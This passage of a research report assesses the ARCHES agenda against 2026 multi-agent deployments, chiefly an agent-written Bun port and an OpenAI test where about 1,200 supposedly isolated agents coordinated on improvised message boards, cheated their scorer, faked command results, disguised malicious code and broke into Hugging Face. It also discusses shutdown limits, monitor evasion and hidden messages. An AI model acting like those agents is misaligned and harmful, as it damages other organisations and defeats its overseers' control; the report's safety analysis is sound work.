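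Foster therefore describes overseeing many agents as a problem of allocating attention. The supervisor needs to know which agents to scrutinize, rather than checking each in turn, and the agents need rules for when to pause and ask. Each interruption takes some of her attention, so asking about everything would be little better than never asking.

### What developers do when they oversee agents

Sumner is one unusually well-placed engineer. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed a wider group of 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Sumner did all four, and his three hours on the porting guide may have been his most valuable contribution, because the guide shaped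 every file that followed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues report that the developers wanted oversight to be efficient rather than perfect. The developers found agent-written code hard to review and took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The study did not measure how often these shortcuts led to mistakes.

The study also has other limits. Twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft because developers elsewhere were reluctant to talk about confidential work. All three researchers worked there too. They found participants through their contacts and chose experienced, frequent users, and they point out that less experienced people would probably find oversight harder. They studied what people do in practice because most empirical research on oversight had used controlled studies of artificial tasks, such as finding mistakes in an AI system's answer.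 Such results are a poor guide to how well someone can supervise several agents for a week.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention. Those who no longer do a task themselves lose the skill to judge it, and those who mostly watch lose track of what is going on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, since the better the machine, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that models learn from human feedback, so careless approvals could be used to train future agents.

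This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people who write with chatbots. It also relies on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, and the two papers share an author, so they are not independent. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that the Bun port had favourable conditions. Sumner had written the first version of Bun by hand and knew what the code was supposed to do. The Rust version deliberately resembles the Zig version, which should help the team understand it. That knowledge could fade now that agents write most of the changes.

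Mitchell and colleagues propose some remedies for those who build agents and others for the organisations that deploy them. Builders should interrupt users at well-chosen points to make them think before approving something important, and should design displays that help them regain an overview. Organisations should train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them between tasks, and have them keep practising the skills they need to judge the agents' work. Rotation requires several qualified people, so it isn't possible for someone who supervises her agents alone.

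### One person at the top, or people at every level

The rotation problem relates to Direction 17, hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning. Critch and Krueger wanted AI systems to send questions up a hierarchy when unsure, preferably one with people at most or all levels.

By his account, Sumner was the only person overseeing the agents during the port. He could read any agent's output and change any loop, so he could intervene anywhere. His corrections went into the instructions and improved later work, a simple form of the learning in Direction 17's name. But he describes no way for an agent to ask him a question. He found the discarded changes, the empty functions and the long comments by watching. The agent that set the storage block to 64 wrote in a comment the kind of doubt that an agent would pass upwards under Direction 17.

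The port could have involved more people. If an engineer can carefully review 500 lines an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, reading the whole port would take about 2,000 hours. That is roughly a year's work for one person, or eleven days' work for 23 people. Sumner estimated that doing the port by hand would take three engineers a year, so a company could have had people read every line and still saved about two thirds of the labour. But it would have lost most of the time saved, or needed many more people at once.

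Anthropic could therefore have afforded to follow Direction 17, but the project would have been slower or harder to organise. Critch and Krueger had warned that organisations might leave people out to work faster. More people did become involved after the merge. Lockwood found that Anthropic employees were contributing more and more changes in July, and people review the fixes that come out of the continuous testing. But they joined after the million lines were in place, and they mostly see proposals that agents have already finished.

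A lone developer doesn't have the option of using 23 people instead of one, but she can have the other half of Direction 17, agents that bring her the right questions. For example, a workflow could collect every comment that describes something as temporary and not finish until she has dealt with the list. That would have caught the storage block, and it would require no new theory.

Accountability for the port is better than Critch and Krueger might have feared, because everybody knows who accepted the code. But making one person responsible for a million lines is a weaker safeguard than having several people who have each examined the part they are responsible for.

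### When tests can stand in for human reading

Tests could do so much of the checking because the new version of Bun was supposed to behave like the old one. Most software projects begin without such a standard. Paul Dix, a programmer whom Willison quotes, thinks this doesn't make the port less impressive, and that agents can refine complex software wherever people can build a good system of checks. If he is right, people will read the checks instead of the program. This only helps if someone other than the agents writes the tests, or at least reads them, since agents that write both the program and its tests can make the same mistake in each.

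Tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Bun's suite didn't catch the regression that affected only release builds or the one that affected only very large projects. Security is even harder to test, because attackers look for inputs that nobody tested. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a project in which agents rewrote 24 widely used C libraries in Rust. The agents had information about the libraries' past vulnerabilities and instructions to avoid them. Even so, a single search by other agents found several of the old vulnerabilities in each new library, on average.

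A mathematical proof can cover every input to a program. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports on a small JavaScript engine that agents wrote in four weeks under one researcher, with proofs that it uses memory safely. One agent coordinated 22 subagents, and agents made 1,395 of the 1,411 changes to the main code. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a small program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the agents' reasoning. But a proof establishes only what its specification states, and the coordinating agent also wrote the specifications. A person overseeing such a project should therefore read the specifications, even if she skips the proofs. SafeJIT is also far smaller than Bun, and proving memory safety does not show that a program does what its users want.

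It also matters how much harm a mistake can do before anyone finds it. Sumner accepted the port into the main code before he was confident enough to release it, and early users then had three months to find faults. The team could repair all 19 regressions afterwards. Testing afterwards is not enough when an agent makes a payment, deletes a customer's records or breaks into another company's computers, because the harm is already done. Either a person has to approve such actions first, or a limit outside the agents has to make them impossible.

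## About 1,200 agents on one message board: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

Direction 15 of ARCHES, relationship taxonomy and detection, concerns groups like this one. Critch and Krueger warned of "unexpectedly well-coordinated interactions among multiple AI systems". A taxonomy would classify the relationships AI systems can have, and detection would let an overseer identify which kind she is seeing.

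Suppose the overseer finds that one agent has sent another a file. The sender may be the receiver's manager, a copy of the receiver with the same task, or a stranger that expects a favour in return. The file looks the same in each case, but the right response differs. Stopping a manager may halt the work of many other agents, while agents that trade favours can carry on without any one partner. Correcting the sender may be enough if it wrongly believes that its owner allows the exchange, but not if it knows the owner would object.

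### From the first note to the shutdown

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5%.

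The two main accounts, OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff members wrote the investigation with one from Redwood Research.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in a shared software service, asking for a missing file |
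| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to agents using the service as a message board. They let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity overloads the service, and OpenAI replaces it with a fresh copy |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and the next day agents start new boards |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents attack Hugging Face, which then locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
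| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 20–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the test and the models involved |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials it had found during its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack.

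Many agents came to the board because they were stuck. OpenAI later found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents took only four hours to find a way of cheating that worked on every task.

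The agents didn't simply use it, because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

### What the records contained

METR's researchers worked from the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and chain of thought. The board had 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which the researchers sorted into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

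The agents wrote their messages in a sort of telegraphic English. The first one on the main board ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". This was a request for ideas, because nothing in the program the agent had to attack used the flaw's output. A person who didn't know the task could hardly guess the meaning, but other agents often understood such messages immediately. METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work.

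METR's researchers first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. So a team of agents can be hard for people to follow even when it writes in familiar words. The board's limit on entry length probably encouraged the abbreviations.

Reading the 63,000 messages at ten seconds each would take 175 hours. The board was active for about 120 hours in the period METR studied, so one person could not have kept up, though a few people working in shifts might have. The transcripts were far longer, often many millions of tokens each. If each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take more than thirty working years.

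### Who was reading

No person seems to have followed the board during the attack. OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought, but mainly those of agents its staff used for coding. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly that their actions were out of bounds. But OpenAI judged this in hindsight, when it knew what to look for, and how useful such an alert is depends on how many false alerts come with it.

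However, an internal OpenAI team had noticed an agent using an earlier message board around 26 May, and the staff who responded to an alert on 27 June traced it to such a board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July that the board existed or how significant the agents' communication was.

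The responders had detected that isolated agents were in contact, but apparently had not identified what kind of group they were forming. Identifying the kind of group falls under the half of Direction 15 that calls for a taxonomy. This was an easy case for detection, since agents that are supposed to be isolated should exchange no messages. In an ordinary agent team, messages are expected, and an overseer would have to tell harmless cooperation from harmful cooperation.

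The agents could have reported the hacking or cheating themselves, but METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered telling a person and none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

### How investigators worked out roles and motives

METR first had to establish which agent had written each message, since any agent could post under any name. For a random sample of 100 messages, its search found the exact action that had produced 93 of them. OpenAI's earlier selection of about 285 transcripts had covered less than a third of the agents' activity. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the researchers estimated this from moments when an agent had happened to see the time.

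They then had a language model pick out the most important messages that agents read and wrote in each stretch of transcript. They matched the messages written with those read to trace which agents had influenced which others. For example, about ten hours after starting the main board, one agent passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others.

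Other agents looked for those with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin the recruits' chances of passing. The agents also developed norms that no designer had given them, such as "HOLD" to make others wait and "VETO" to forbid an action. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset from a stolen account. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. These norms did not always work as well, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan.

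To study why agents joined the attack, METR had analysis agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the hour with the most newcomers. An agent could have several reasons, and these were among the most common.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
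| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents' readiness to help one another is hard to interpret. Many had seen an answer they weren't supposed to see and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One of them agreed to end its run for the others' benefit, reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". An agent that thinks it has nothing to lose may make such a sacrifice without caring much about the others. Direction 15 calls for a method to separate an agent's beliefs from its aims, and METR's evidence isn't enough to do that here.

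Training may also explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes the habit carried over to improvised channels. During one of the model's training runs, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply.

Agents did much of this analysis. METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly to run GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

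They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent replied that the first may have made too much of it, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the board. METR found no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but doubts that it would have noticed one. The investigators relied on agents' reports about other agents and had too little time to check most of those reports.

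### What remains disputed

METR and OpenAI differ on the agents' motive. METR found that around 60% of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and roughly 30% in solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions, and Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers. METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the classifications carefully. The motive matters for prevention because guarding the solutions better might deter agents that want answers, but agents that want to understand their scorer may search anywhere that could hold a clue.

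They also seem to disagree about whether the agents altered the records. METR found faked command results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the logs correctly recorded what each agent received, even where that differed from what the computer had done. METR and OpenAI agree that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed little interest in deceiving human reviewers.

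The scope of the investigation is also disputed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to cover only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, but almost everything it reviewed dates from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response, the later break-in to OpenAI's systems, or how the behaviour arose in training. METR wants full investigations to answer that last question, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

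OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment beyond the computing credits and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its editing decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. METR tested how complete its data was, so I trust its account of the board fairly well, but OpenAI is the only source for the causes in training.

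### How well the warning fits

The case matches the warning in several ways. The agents had a single owner and ran separately, linked only by short messages and files. The owner did not expect them to cooperate. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Testing each agent separately would have revealed some willingness to break rules, but not what hundreds of them could do together.

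The description "well-coordinated" is only partly right. In the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to get past the scorer they had imagined, and METR can't say how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them. METR also suspects that its analysis agents overstated how impressive the coordination was.

Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents used the board. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled agents. But of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, more than 90% took part in the attack.

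The incident was far from the catastrophe ARCHES describes, which requires a system that no group of humans could stop. Hugging Face locked the agents out within about three days, and the agents were only trying to pass a test. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless calls it "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. I find the delay most worrying. OpenAI took twelve days from the first message on the main board to discover what its agents had done.

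### Stopping all the agents, or nearly all

Shutting down a group raises two problems that Critch and Krueger left open. Suppose a bank has some agents that send payments and others that check them for fraud. If it stops them all, nobody gets paid. If it stops only the checkers, or if the senders fail to stop, fraudulent payments go through. The bank would have to stop the senders first and have people ready to make urgent payments. To plan this, it needs to know how the agents depend on one another, which is another use for the taxonomy in Direction 15.

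Stopping every agent also becomes harder as their number grows. If a stop command works on each agent 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,200 keeps running is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. To be 99% sure of stopping them all, the command could fail on each agent only about once in 120,000 times.

The July containment provides little evidence about the first problem, because these agents were taking a test and nobody depended on their work. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customers' data. The shutdown did hinder the investigation, because OpenAI had locked the research model away and METR could not question it.

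There is more evidence on the second problem. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis rated as the attack's most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents continued, and on 13 July they gained administrator access to OpenAI's shared software service.

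Once OpenAI acted, the shutdown took several days. On 20 July it stopped the test, closed 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July, its staff reported that everything using this family of models had stopped. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more version.

The agents' work could also outlast them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material the earlier ones had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. ARCHES asked what shutting down a system means if it can first copy its code elsewhere. These agents didn't need to copy their code, because any capable agent that found their notes and keys could continue the work.

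OpenAI now expects its staff to pause any activity that triggers a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. This rule makes sense for tests, where stopping does little harm, but at the bank it could stop the fraud checks while payments were still going out.

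## Whether the builders of agent teams drew on ARCHES

OpenAI wrote its new rule for pausing tests after its agents had broken into another company's computers. It could not have taken the rule from ARCHES, which has no research direction for regaining control of many systems. But ARCHES did describe other things that people later built, including AI middle managers that write reports and machines that write to each other in readable language. The builders may have got these ideas from ARCHES, from an older source, or from their own work on agent teams.

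### What the builders cited

Most builders gave practical reasons for their designs. MetaGPT's developers copied the procedures of a software company to keep mistakes from accumulating. Anthropic wanted its research system to search in parallel, and Google wanted agents from different companies to work together. Each of these reasons would be enough to explain the design without the concern about human extinction that motivated ARCHES.

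Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents because developers were relying on rules of thumb. They relate their work to surveys and tests of language-model agents and also cite research on human teams. Their introduction and review of earlier work do not mention ARCHES, Dec-POMDPs, invented languages or scalable oversight (the study of how weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems).

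Liu and colleagues do start from the Dec-POMDP, because they train their team of language models and need a shared reward to do so. Critch and Krueger recommended the Dec-POMDP in ARCHES, but it is eighteen years older than their paper.

The safety literature is a better place to look for influence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a guide written for Australia's industry department on how organisations can govern their agents. The first of its three settings, in which one organisation governs every agent, is almost the same as single/multi delegation. Yet ARCHES is not among its 104 references. They do include *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Krueger co-wrote, about people losing influence to AI step by step.

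Their references also include three works on many agents: *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). Krueger co-wrote the first, so ideas from ARCHES could have reached the Australian guide through him without a citation. We can't establish that without knowing what he contributed.

The sources that Reid and colleagues cite for particular recommendations are more informative. They suggest mapping how information flows between agents, which would help with Direction 15, and they cite a guide to OpenTelemetry, a tool that programmers use to follow a request through a computer system. They also suggest having a program reword each message before another agent reads it. If one agent signals to another by writing "large" instead of "big", the rewording will probably destroy the signal. ARCHES had raised the danger of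 hidden messages, but they cite a 2023 paper by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt for this suggestion.

On one point, Reid and colleagues recommend the opposite of what ARCHES proposed. Critch and Krueger wanted to penalise machines during training for messages that people can't understand. The guide by Reid and colleagues advises developers to keep the scores of legibility monitors out of training, because agents trained on them may learn to evade the monitor. The translation agents that learned to write English-looking text with the wrong meaning suggest that this danger is real. Someone working from ARCHES could have changed their mind after seeing such results, but nothing in the guide suggests that Reid and colleagues started from ARCHES.

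Similar vocabulary doesn't establish whether the builders drew on ARCHES either. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, report that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* names three ways for agents to fail together: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination and collusion resemble the two dangers in ARCHES, too little coordination and too much. But economists were writing about collusion long before AI agents existed, and Reid and colleagues cite George Stigler's 1964 paper on the subject.

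### What a missing citation is worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance that ARCHES influenced a certain paper, and that a paper it influenced would cite it half the time. If the paper doesn't cite ARCHES, the chance falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 11%. A company blog post might cite ARCHES only one time in twenty even if ARCHES had influenced it, so a missing citation there lowers the chance only to 19%. The starting figures are arbitrary, but they show why the absence of ARCHES from a list of 104 references is stronger evidence against influence than its absence from Anthropic's or Cognition's posts.

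One study and one guide are also a small sample, and neither describes how a company designed its own team. Ideas can spread through conversations and teaching. Critch taught a course at Berkeley in 2018 using the single/multi labels, and Cemri and colleagues later did their study of agent team failures at the same university. The ideas might have spread this way without being documented, but the shared university is no evidence that they did.

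A citation wouldn't prove influence, since authors often add references after finishing the work. The best evidence would be a builder's statement that she chose a design because of ARCHES. The builders' explanations described in this report include no such statement.

### Older ancestors

The idea of a lead agent is much older than ARCHES. In the Contract Net, a protocol from 1980, a computer with a task announces it to others, which reply with bids. The first computer awards the task to the best bidder, which may split it up and announce the parts in the same way before reporting the result. Anthropic's lead agent does much the same, except that it creates its subagents instead of asking for bids.

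The agent languages of the 1990s already had many of the features of Agent2Agent. In KQML, one of the best known, each message had a label for its purpose, such as asking or telling, and separate fields for the sender, the receiver and the vocabulary it used. Agents could also advertise their abilities, as they now do with Agent Cards.

The idea of using layers of managers came from hierarchical reinforcement learning. In the feudal version that Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton published in 1993, a manager sets tasks for the managers below it and rewards them for obeying, even if the task does not help the manager reach its own goal.

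*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) names three older traditions for the human side of the arrangement. The first is Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, developed for automated machinery. In it, a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. Under the second, management theory, someone who delegates should set goals and limits beforehand and judge the result afterwards. The third, principal-agent theory, comes from economics and deals with how to delegate to someone who knows things you don't.

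Sumner did everything on Sheridan's list during the Bun port, but he could have learned it all from ordinary software practice. Software teams divide work into lists of tasks, keep separate copies of a project, review each other's code and run tests.

But Baum and colleagues warn that human delegation relies on things that agents lack. An employee picks up unwritten expectations at work, and her manager can ask her whether she sees why something matters. An agent needs those expectations in writing. In their example, the head of a research group has to tell her agent, which handles dozens of messages an hour, that unpublished results are confidential. Most programmers wouldn't need a rule against discarding a colleague's unsaved work, but Sumner's agents did. So the older traditions better explain where the structure of agent teams could have come from than how to make such teams safe.

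### Critch's scores and his forecast

In his November 2020 essay, Critch assessed ten existing areas of AI research. He scored each out of 10 for how much it could help existential safety, how much researchers would learn from it, and how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. The table shows six of the areas.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
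|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (learning what people want) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The essay has a category for one human with many systems, but Critch put none of the ten areas in it. He classed multi-agent reinforcement learning as research on many systems and no humans. Most of the work on training language models as a team still fits that description.

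Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a helpfulness score of only 2 because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines that might endanger society. He saw the most promise in getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, which could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets. But he thought even this could help machines collude and gradually leave people out.

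Critch had a different reason for forecasting that the area would no longer be neglected by 2030. Agents that learn together keep changing the problem for one another, which gives a learning algorithm a steady supply of new challenges. He expected the area to keep growing because researchers would want those challenges. He did not expect it to become more concerned with the public good unless arguments like his changed the field.

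Companies did start to use fleets of agents, but most of these fleets draw little on multi-agent reinforcement learning, because their developers rely on prompts instead of joint training. Research on joint training has also grown, including work by Liu and colleagues and their successors, but it is too early to judge a forecast for 2030. The case closest to Critch's fear is the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, a model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate.

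### Preparing methods before regulators ask for them

Critch thought researchers could do the most for existential safety by anticipating the "governance demands" of the next 10 to 30 years, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society.

Suppose a government wants inspectors to read everything that a bank's agents tell each other. If nobody knows how to make that possible, the bank can call the demand unreasonable. That objection is much harder to make if researchers have published a method that works, or if a competitor already complies. Critch called this legitimising a demand, and he said companies can resist a demand far more easily when the methods for meeting it are ten years away than when they are one year away. He also insisted that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

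The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, replying to Critch, accepted this aim but disagreed about which research served it. He expected most demands to be for AI systems with some loosely worded property, such as fairness. Researchers would first work out which behaviour has the property, then train systems to behave that way, then make sure they still do so in unfamiliar conditions. The second step is close to preference learning and the third is robustness, the two areas Critch had scored lowest. Shah gave the example of a system that almost never deceives people into thinking it is human.

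Paul Christiano, another researcher in the field, doubted that the problems of many people and many AI systems needed much new computer science. He argued that once developers can make one system do what one person wants, firms and governments can use the same techniques, and AI systems that represent people can take part in markets and democracies. He thought improving institutions before AI changes them was very important, but would mostly not look like AI research.

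Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't make society healthier, and may speed it towards a bad outcome. He wanted systems that fit into society because others can see what the systems are doing and that it is beneficial and fair. This exchange was about many owners, so it applies only partly to one person's team. But it bears on whether satisfying the owner is enough, since a company could be happy with a team whose decisions nobody outside the company can follow.

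They also disagreed about what better methods for making AI reliable would achieve. Critch thought companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better methods would mostly bring the release forward. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so better methods would also make the released system more reliable.

Some evidence now supports each view. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 while acknowledging that the model can pass on subagents' claims without checking them, which suggests that reliability is one consideration among several. But Reid and colleagues report that many agent systems never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise. Research that satisfied those assessors would lead to the earlier release of such systems, as Critch expected.

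Daniel Filan objected that governance demands can be unjust or useless, for example when an industry captures its regulator and gets rules that keep competitors out. Critch agreed that researchers should serve legitimate demands. Filan's point applies to agent teams, because under a badly designed demand for oversight, a person could have to approve everything an agent does and then be blamed for whatever she missed. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis that calls such a person a "liability sponge".

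### Europe's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, monitor them and, where appropriate, interrupt them. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Coding and research agents generally are not, so Article 14 would not normally cover teams like Anthropic's research system or the agents that ported Bun.

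Suppose an employer uses a lead agent to divide 5,000 job applications among 25 subagents, and the team then emails the rejections. Existing methods would let the employer record what each agent read and decided, and require a person's approval before the team sends anything. Nannini and colleagues recommend suspending only the work that depends on the action awaiting approval, so the agents could go on reading applications while someone checks the rejections.

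Reid and colleagues offer methods for managing and testing reviewers. The employer could limit how many cases each reviewer handles, and slow the agents down or add reviewers when there are too many cases. She could slip known mistakes into the queue to see whether the reviewers catch them. She could ask reviewers to reconstruct how the team reached a past decision, and measure how often they get it right. Much of this is management rather than AI research, which supports Christiano's view of what kind of work is needed.

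Showing that the oversight is effective is much harder. Nannini and colleagues think Article 14 requires matching the amount of human oversight to the risk of each action before the agent takes it, and they say no existing system can do this. They also find almost no validated tests of how agents behave in teams. They conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

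Baum and colleagues think part of the problem lies in the idea of oversight behind the law. That idea suits systems that pause at identifiable decisions, where a person can step in. The employer gains little from having agents if she approves every step, but if she reviews only the overall results, she may not discover a bias until the team has rejected hundreds of people. They propose that before the team starts, she write down its rules, its values and when it should ask a person, and that she revise these after each round of work. Sumner worked in much this way, apart from the conditions for asking a person.

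In early 2026 the EU's AI Office had not published guidance specifically about agents either, and the draft standard on human oversight had not yet gone out for public comment. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

This supports half of Critch's argument. Legislators wrote the oversight duty for AI systems in general before researchers had shown that a person can oversee a team of agents. So a demand can become law before the methods to meet it exist. But such a law is hard to apply without those methods, and starting work on them in 2020 would have been useful.

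Shah's approach works better for Article 50 of the Act, which requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. This is close to his example, and a developer can train an agent to say so. Effective oversight, however, depends not only on the agents but also on how much the reviewer has to read, whether she understands it and whether she has the authority to stop the work.

### The American standards initiative

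The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, but it is still collecting information and can't yet hold anyone to a finished standard. Nannini and colleagues report that NIST asked the public in January for information on several risks, including instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, corrupted data, and agents that satisfy the letter of a goal but not its purpose. It also asked about governance controls and managing agents' identities.

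Research on securing agent teams was closer to practical use than research on overseeing them. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy problem" for cases where a program without permission for an action gets a more privileged program to carry it out. For example, a subagent that may not make payments could ask the accounting agent to make one. Nannini and colleagues describe a proposed system, SEAgent, that controls such requests where messages pass between agents, instead of relying on each agent's instructions. Security researchers could adapt an existing idea, and companies had an obvious reason to want the result. These advantages were weaker for research on checking whether a lead agent's report is faithful.

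### What independent arrival proves

The builders' difficulties are better evidence that ARCHES described real problems if they had never heard of it, because someone who has read a warning may see the problem where it doesn't exist. Cognition's engineers complained because their product suffered when agents failed to pass on what others needed to know, not because they had a theory to confirm.

ARCHES still deserves only limited credit for foresight. Critch and Krueger deliberately chose twenty-nine directions from varied areas of AI research so as not to overlook anything important, and some directions in a list that long were likely to become relevant. ARCHES and the builders also both drew on human organisations, so we should expect some similarity even if ARCHES had no influence on the builders.

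The fact that builders reached these ideas independently also suggests that parts of the research would have happened without ARCHES, as Critch and Krueger expected. Companies had good commercial reasons to coordinate agents and to let them write in English. ARCHES could have made a difference to those parts mainly by getting the work done earlier or with more attention to safety, and there is no sign that it did.

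ARCHES could have made more of a difference where the work isn't profitable. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations keep some decisions for people, so that people don't lose the skill to judge the agents' work. This makes a team slower and more expensive, at least at first, and a company under competitive pressure is unlikely to come up with it on its own.
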